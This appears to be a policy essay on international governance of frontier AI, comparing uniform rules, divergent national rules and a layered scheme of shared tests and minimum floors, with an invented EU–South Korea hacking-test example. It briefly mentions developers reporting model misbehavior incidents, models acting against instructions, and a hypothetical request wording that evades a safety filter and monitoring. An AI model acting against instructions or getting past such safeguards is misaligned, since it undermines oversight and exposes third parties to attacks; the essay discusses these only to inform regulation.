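The proposals address thresholds and penalties, but none clearly assigns anyone to decide whether two regimes are equivalent or to review a regulator's decision. So each regulator would have to judge every other regime for itself. If the EU, California, New York, Illinois, South Korea and China all assessed one another, they would make 30 separate decisions (6 × 5), and a seventh regime would add 12 more.

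A common reviewer could examine each of the six regimes once and publish its findings, much as the Basel Committee's peer reviewers do for banking rules. Each government could still decide whether another regime's protection was good enough. Without these reviews, the AI Office and New York could reach opposite conclusions about the same South Korean rule, and a developer might never learn whether they had different evidence or tolerated different levels of risk.

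## The case for common measurement with different rules

Without a common reviewer, regulators could adopt the same rules to avoid having to compare regimes. They could also keep different rules and accept that some comparisons will be wrong. Several recent proposals fall between these options and would have regulators share tests, incident categories and minimum requirements, while each keeps its own rules on safeguards and enforcement.

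### The argument for one set of rules

1. Harm from a frontier model crosses borders.
2. The weakest regime therefore determines how exposed everyone is.
3. A regulator that has accepted foreign rules as equivalent will not notice in time that they are weak.

If all this is true, every country should adopt the same rules.

There is good evidence that harm crosses borders. Such harm can come from stolen weights, break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, and engineered pathogens. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker can release a pathogen far from where a model helped to design it.

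The claim about the weakest regime is roughly right for stolen weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that five regimes each leave a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic theft and a sixth leaves 10%. The chance of at least one such theft in a year is 1 − 0.99^5 × 0.9, or about 14%. Bringing the sixth regime up to the standard of the others would reduce this to about 6%, while eliminating the risk in the other five would reduce it only to 10%. The claim is less accurate for fraud and other harms that grow with the number of users, because a lax country with few users adds little risk unless foreigners can open accounts there.

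Loose rules also matter less in a country where nobody develops frontier models, though they might attract developers, a problem known as regulatory arbitrage. The United Nations University article on regulatory arbitrage warns that companies facing burdensome safety audits may move their work, but gives no example of one that has. A company that sells in Europe would gain little by moving, because the AI Act would still apply. A company could gain more by moving work that the Act doesn't cover, such as running an unreleased model internally.

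American states have so far made their rules stricter, with New York and Illinois going further than California. This is the opposite of a race to the bottom, in which governments loosen their rules in turn to help their own companies. The evidence of pressure between companies is stronger. OpenAI said that pausing its training runs in September had "a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in presenting itself this way, but Anthropic has also made some of its commitments depend on what competitors do.

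European regulators' experience with the 737 MAX supports the claim that a regulator may notice a weakness in another country's oversight too late. But identical rules would not have helped them, because the problem lay in how the FAA applied its rules. Companies can be slow to reveal problems too. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents of model misbehavior months after they happened, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Common tests, inspections and prompt incident reports would expose a weak regime sooner, and countries can share these without having the same rules.

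### The argument for different rules

1. Nobody knows which safeguards work best.
2. Different rules produce evidence about this, and they stop every country from making the same mistake.
3. How much risk to accept is a political choice.

On this view, each country should keep its own rules.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how thin the evidence is. People discussing AI safety often infer how severe a harm would be without having observed it, and two organisations can mean different things by the same safety claim. Still, regulators can know that a safeguard is better than nothing without knowing which one is best, and few people would see any value in leaving model weights unprotected as an experiment.

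Regulators can learn from different rules only if somebody measures the results the same way. The rules also have to lead to different practices, which they may not if a company applies the strictest rule everywhere. Trager and colleagues give the example of Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, which adopted EU privacy policy to keep access to the European market.

A single institute could compare safeguards before any country chose one, so the comparison does not require different national rules. Suppose one filter lets through 5% of dangerous requests and another lets through 10%. Testers who tried about 435 such requests on each filter would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

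Whether different rules protect against a shared mistake depends on the harm. Suppose any safeguard has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden flaw (also an invented figure). If two countries require the same safeguard, there is a 10% chance that both fail. If they require different ones with independent flaws, the chance that both fail drops to 1%, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 19%. That trade is worthwhile for harms that stay in one country, since the other can help, but not for an engineered virus, because a failure in either country could harm both. For such harms, requiring both safeguards on every model would be better, because an attacker would have to get past both.

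The premise about politics is the most solid, because no test can establish how much risk people should accept. Trager and colleagues agree that societies' values differ and do not want "one-size-fits-all" regulation. But a country that tolerates a higher chance of a pandemic also exposes its neighbours, who had no vote in the decision. The case for national choice is therefore strongest for harms that mostly affect the country making the choice.

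### Sharing measurements, keeping safeguards separate

The argument for a layered arrangement combines parts of both:

1. Regulators can compare regimes only if they measure them in the same way.
2. Agreeing on a measurement does not commit a country to a level of risk.
3. Some harms are severe enough, and cross borders easily enough, that every country should meet a minimum floor.
4. Above the floor, a regulator with common data can judge whether foreign safeguards are good enough.

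Both of the other arguments depend on common measurement, which would expose weak regimes in one case and help governments learn from different safeguards in the other. The claim that measurement is neutral is more doubtful, and a minimum standard is harder to agree on than a test because it obliges governments to act. Three existing proposals each contain part of the arrangement.

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September 2026, OpenAI called for the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models, working through CAISI and the other national institutes. The standards could cover how to measure AI's contribution to its own development, which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). They "would not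 be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether and how to put them into law.

Common measurement would make regimes easier to compare, but it sets no minimum requirements. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI considers the difficulty of collective action one of the main problems to solve. A standard that any government may ignore does not solve it, since a government could still give its companies an advantage by requiring less of them. In November, OpenAI went further and proposed limits on capability, but InfoCom reports that it left open how to enforce them and what role governments would have.

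*The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes a common format for test results. Every report to the AI Office would summarize the model version tested, the testers' access, their elicitation methods, their statistics and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read the summary and apply its own threshold without ordering a second test. Testers could still use different methods, which might reveal different risks. Christoph expects the format to spread, especially in countries that import AI and don't plan to build their own, because it would be cheaper for a company than preparing a separate package for every country.

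A common format would not make the results comparable. A summary might easily leave out small differences in testers' code, like those that caused the mismatched maths scores in the Network's first exercise. Regulators would sometimes need the code and logs as well, but the format would let them see which results are worth checking this closely.

Trager and colleagues propose a stronger remedy for weak regimes, an International AI Organization that would certify governments instead of companies. It would check that a country had adopted minimum rules and could enforce them. It would probably also assess results, as the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, does using eleven outcomes for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries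 advanced chips. The United States already does something similar with airlines. The FAA can bar a country's airlines if it finds that the country's safety oversight falls short of ICAO's standards.

Under the proposal, enforcing the bans can also be a condition of certification, so a member that ignored them would risk its own certificate. But if one large market left, others might follow. The numbers in a floor would also need regular revision. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested licensing models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's safety duties now start.

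Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, warn of two common failures. An organisation can hold a certificate without really changing its practice, or a certification programme can fail to achieve its goal. Checking whether a government can enforce its rules would help with the first failure. The second is harder to detect when the goal is to prevent very rare disasters, so a certifier would need the kind of common tests and incident reports that OpenAI and Christoph propose.

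| Proposal | What would be common | What each government would decide | Consequence for a weak regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Capability measurements, triggers for human review, incident categories | Whether to use the standards at all | None |
| Christoph | The format of evaluation summaries | Its own thresholds and rules | Other regulators can see how thin its evidence is |
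| Trager and colleagues | Minimum rules and the ability to enforce them | How to implement them, and whether to exceed them | Loss of access to members' markets |

### One hacking test, two sets of safeguards

Suppose that in 2028 the EU and South Korea share a hacking test, a simulated attack on a company's network. Testers run it 50 times on each model with the model's safeguards switched off. The two sides have also agreed that, at a minimum, a developer may not offer a model to the public without extra safeguards if the test shows with 95% confidence that the model succeeds more than 5% of the time.

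The EU and South Korea disagree about which safeguards to require. The EU requires developers to sell access only to vetted customers. South Korea lets anyone buy access but requires developers to use a filter, monitor accounts and cut off suspicious ones. All the rules and figures in this example are invented.

The Korean institute tests the San Francisco company's latest model, which completes the attack in 12 of the 50 attempts. This result is consistent with true success rates from about 13% to 38%, so the floor applies in both places. The institute sends the AI Office its code, settings and logs, and the AI Office makes ten attempts of its own as a check. Ten failures would be a good reason to look at the logs again, but they would not prove the Korean result wrong, because a model with a true success rate of 24% has a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

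The company has already built the filter and monitoring for South Korea and asks the AI Office to accept them in place of vetting. The AI Office wants to keep the model's hacking skills away from criminals, so the two regulators pay testers to pose as criminals and record how often the testers get real help with an attack. They succeed in 9 of 300 trials (3%) against vetting and 12 of 300 (4%) against the Korean safeguards.

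The difference is one percentage point, with a margin of error of about three. The Korean safeguards could therefore be slightly better than vetting or up to four points worse. If the AI Office announced beforehand that it would tolerate a difference of five points, it should accept them. If it would tolerate only two, it should refuse for now. Settling the question would then take about 2,600 trials of each arrangement, assuming the true difference is one point. The AI Office still has to make a political decision about risk, but it does so by choosing the difference it will tolerate before the trials begin.

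Developers also need to know that number. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government measure their models' hacking ability. The result could lead to limits on a model's distribution and sale, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter article from that month, argued that nobody knew which safeguards would satisfy the government. It predicted that without a published standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release.

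In this example, the AI Office has announced a tolerance of five points, so it accepts the Korean safeguards for two years, with conditions. Its decision covers only misuse by customers, so the company must still follow European rules on theft. The decision applies only to the tested versions of the model and the safeguards, running on servers the company controls. The company must report any change to them, and the Korean ministry must pass on serious incidents within three days.

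The company also had to vet its European customers until the AI Office decided. Without this rule, a slow regulator would in effect have approved the Korean safeguards by doing nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar weakness in OpenAI's blueprint for American law, which would let developers release a model if CAISI did not finish its evaluation by a deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing.

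Five months later, a researcher finds a way to word requests that gets past the filter and the monitoring in 30% of attempts. The ministry reports this to the AI Office, which suspends its acceptance the same day, so the company must resume vetting its European customers. South Korea gives the company two weeks to repair the safeguards. After the repair, testers repeat the trials, and the AI Office either restores its acceptance or publishes its reasons for ending it.

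Each regulator has followed its own rules, but for those two weeks a criminal with a Korean account can still attack a European hospital. To prevent this, the floor would also need a rule for when members must stop public access everywhere, for instance when more than 10% of attempts get past a safeguard.

### Objections to the layered arrangement

Even a common measurement involves value judgements. Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’* reports that some companies count any help from AI in improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others mean AI that improves itself without people. It has been happening for years under the broad definition, but OpenAI says it is not happening yet under the narrow one. Two governments that both promised to act when it began could therefore act years apart if they used different definitions.

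OpenAI's proposal for common severity levels, described in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, has the same difficulty, because someone would have to decide whether stolen model weights are worse than a single death. Regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by sharing facts instead of rankings. Each report would record how many people were hurt, what was lost, whether weights left the company and whether the model acted against instructions. Each country would then apply its own scale.

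That would not remove the problem entirely, because officials tend to concentrate on what they have agreed to measure. If countries shared a test for hacking but not one for manipulation, manipulation would probably get less attention and money, even though the EU treats it as one of the main risks.

A shared minimum could also become a maximum, because companies can argue that any country asking for more is departing from the agreed standard. OpenAI (2025) made a similar argument to California's governor, urging the state to align its rules with national and emerging global standards and warning that a patchwork of rules could slow innovation without improving safety. A year later, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place" and supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

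The floor should not depend on what companies support in a given year. The agreement could state that members may always require more than the floor, and could tighten the floor automatically each year unless members voted against it. Members might still want to limit repeated testing, which a government can use to obstruct foreign companies. Trager and colleagues note that the IEC's certification systems forbid countries to duplicate one another's tests. For frontier models, a second test may reveal something the first one missed, so it would be better to allow repeat tests and make the country that wants them pay.

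Companies will probably have a large influence on the standards. OpenAI has made its own proposal and helped to found the Appia Foundation, which will turn standards into practical criteria for outside assessors, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Two of the twelve people who wrote the 2023 proposal for certifying governments worked at Microsoft.

Rules that an industry asks for can be good. Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation* recounts that American airline leaders asked for federal oversight in the 1920s because they thought commercial flying could not succeed without it. But AI developers have weaker commercial reasons to want demanding tests, because many victims of an AI-assisted attack would never have used the model, whereas a plane crash harms the airline's own customers.

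Voting rules could limit companies' influence. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, gives equal voting power to its environmental, social and economic members, and Trager and colleagues consider it an example to follow. Equal votes would help more with choosing a minimum standard than with designing a test of a model's hacking ability, because developers would still know the most about their models. Governments would need skilled testers of their own. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry.

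Open-weight models are a harder problem. If the company in the example had published its model's weights, anyone could have run the model without vetting, a filter or monitoring, and the AI Office would have had no safeguards to compare. Lehane expects open models to get closer to today's frontier, although most now compete on cost and control instead.

The argument for uniform rules is stronger for published weights, because if one country permits publication, every other country is exposed and nobody can reverse it. The floor should therefore include a common rule on when developers may publish weights, based on tests of the model without its safeguards. If a country outside the agreement allowed publication, members could use the common test to find out how dangerous the model was and warn hospitals and banks to fix their systems. That would help, but much less than keeping the weights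 private.

The United States and China could also stay outside. Trump has called even the White House Accord only "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the regime and use access to their markets to attract others. This might persuade a small country that wants to export AI services, but it would put little pressure on the United States, because members that banned American models would lose many of the best ones.

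Self-interest might persuade the United States to join at least the common measurements. OpenAI argues that if the country doesn't lead, a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" will develop around it (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*). American and Chinese officials have also discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to pose a national security risk (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). To do that, they would have to agree on which incidents count, so they might share an incident category long before they accepted a floor.

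Other countries can begin without the United States and China. The EU's AI Office can already test American and Chinese models sold in Europe without either government's consent, and it could publish the results in a common format. It would have much less access to models that developers use only in their own countries.
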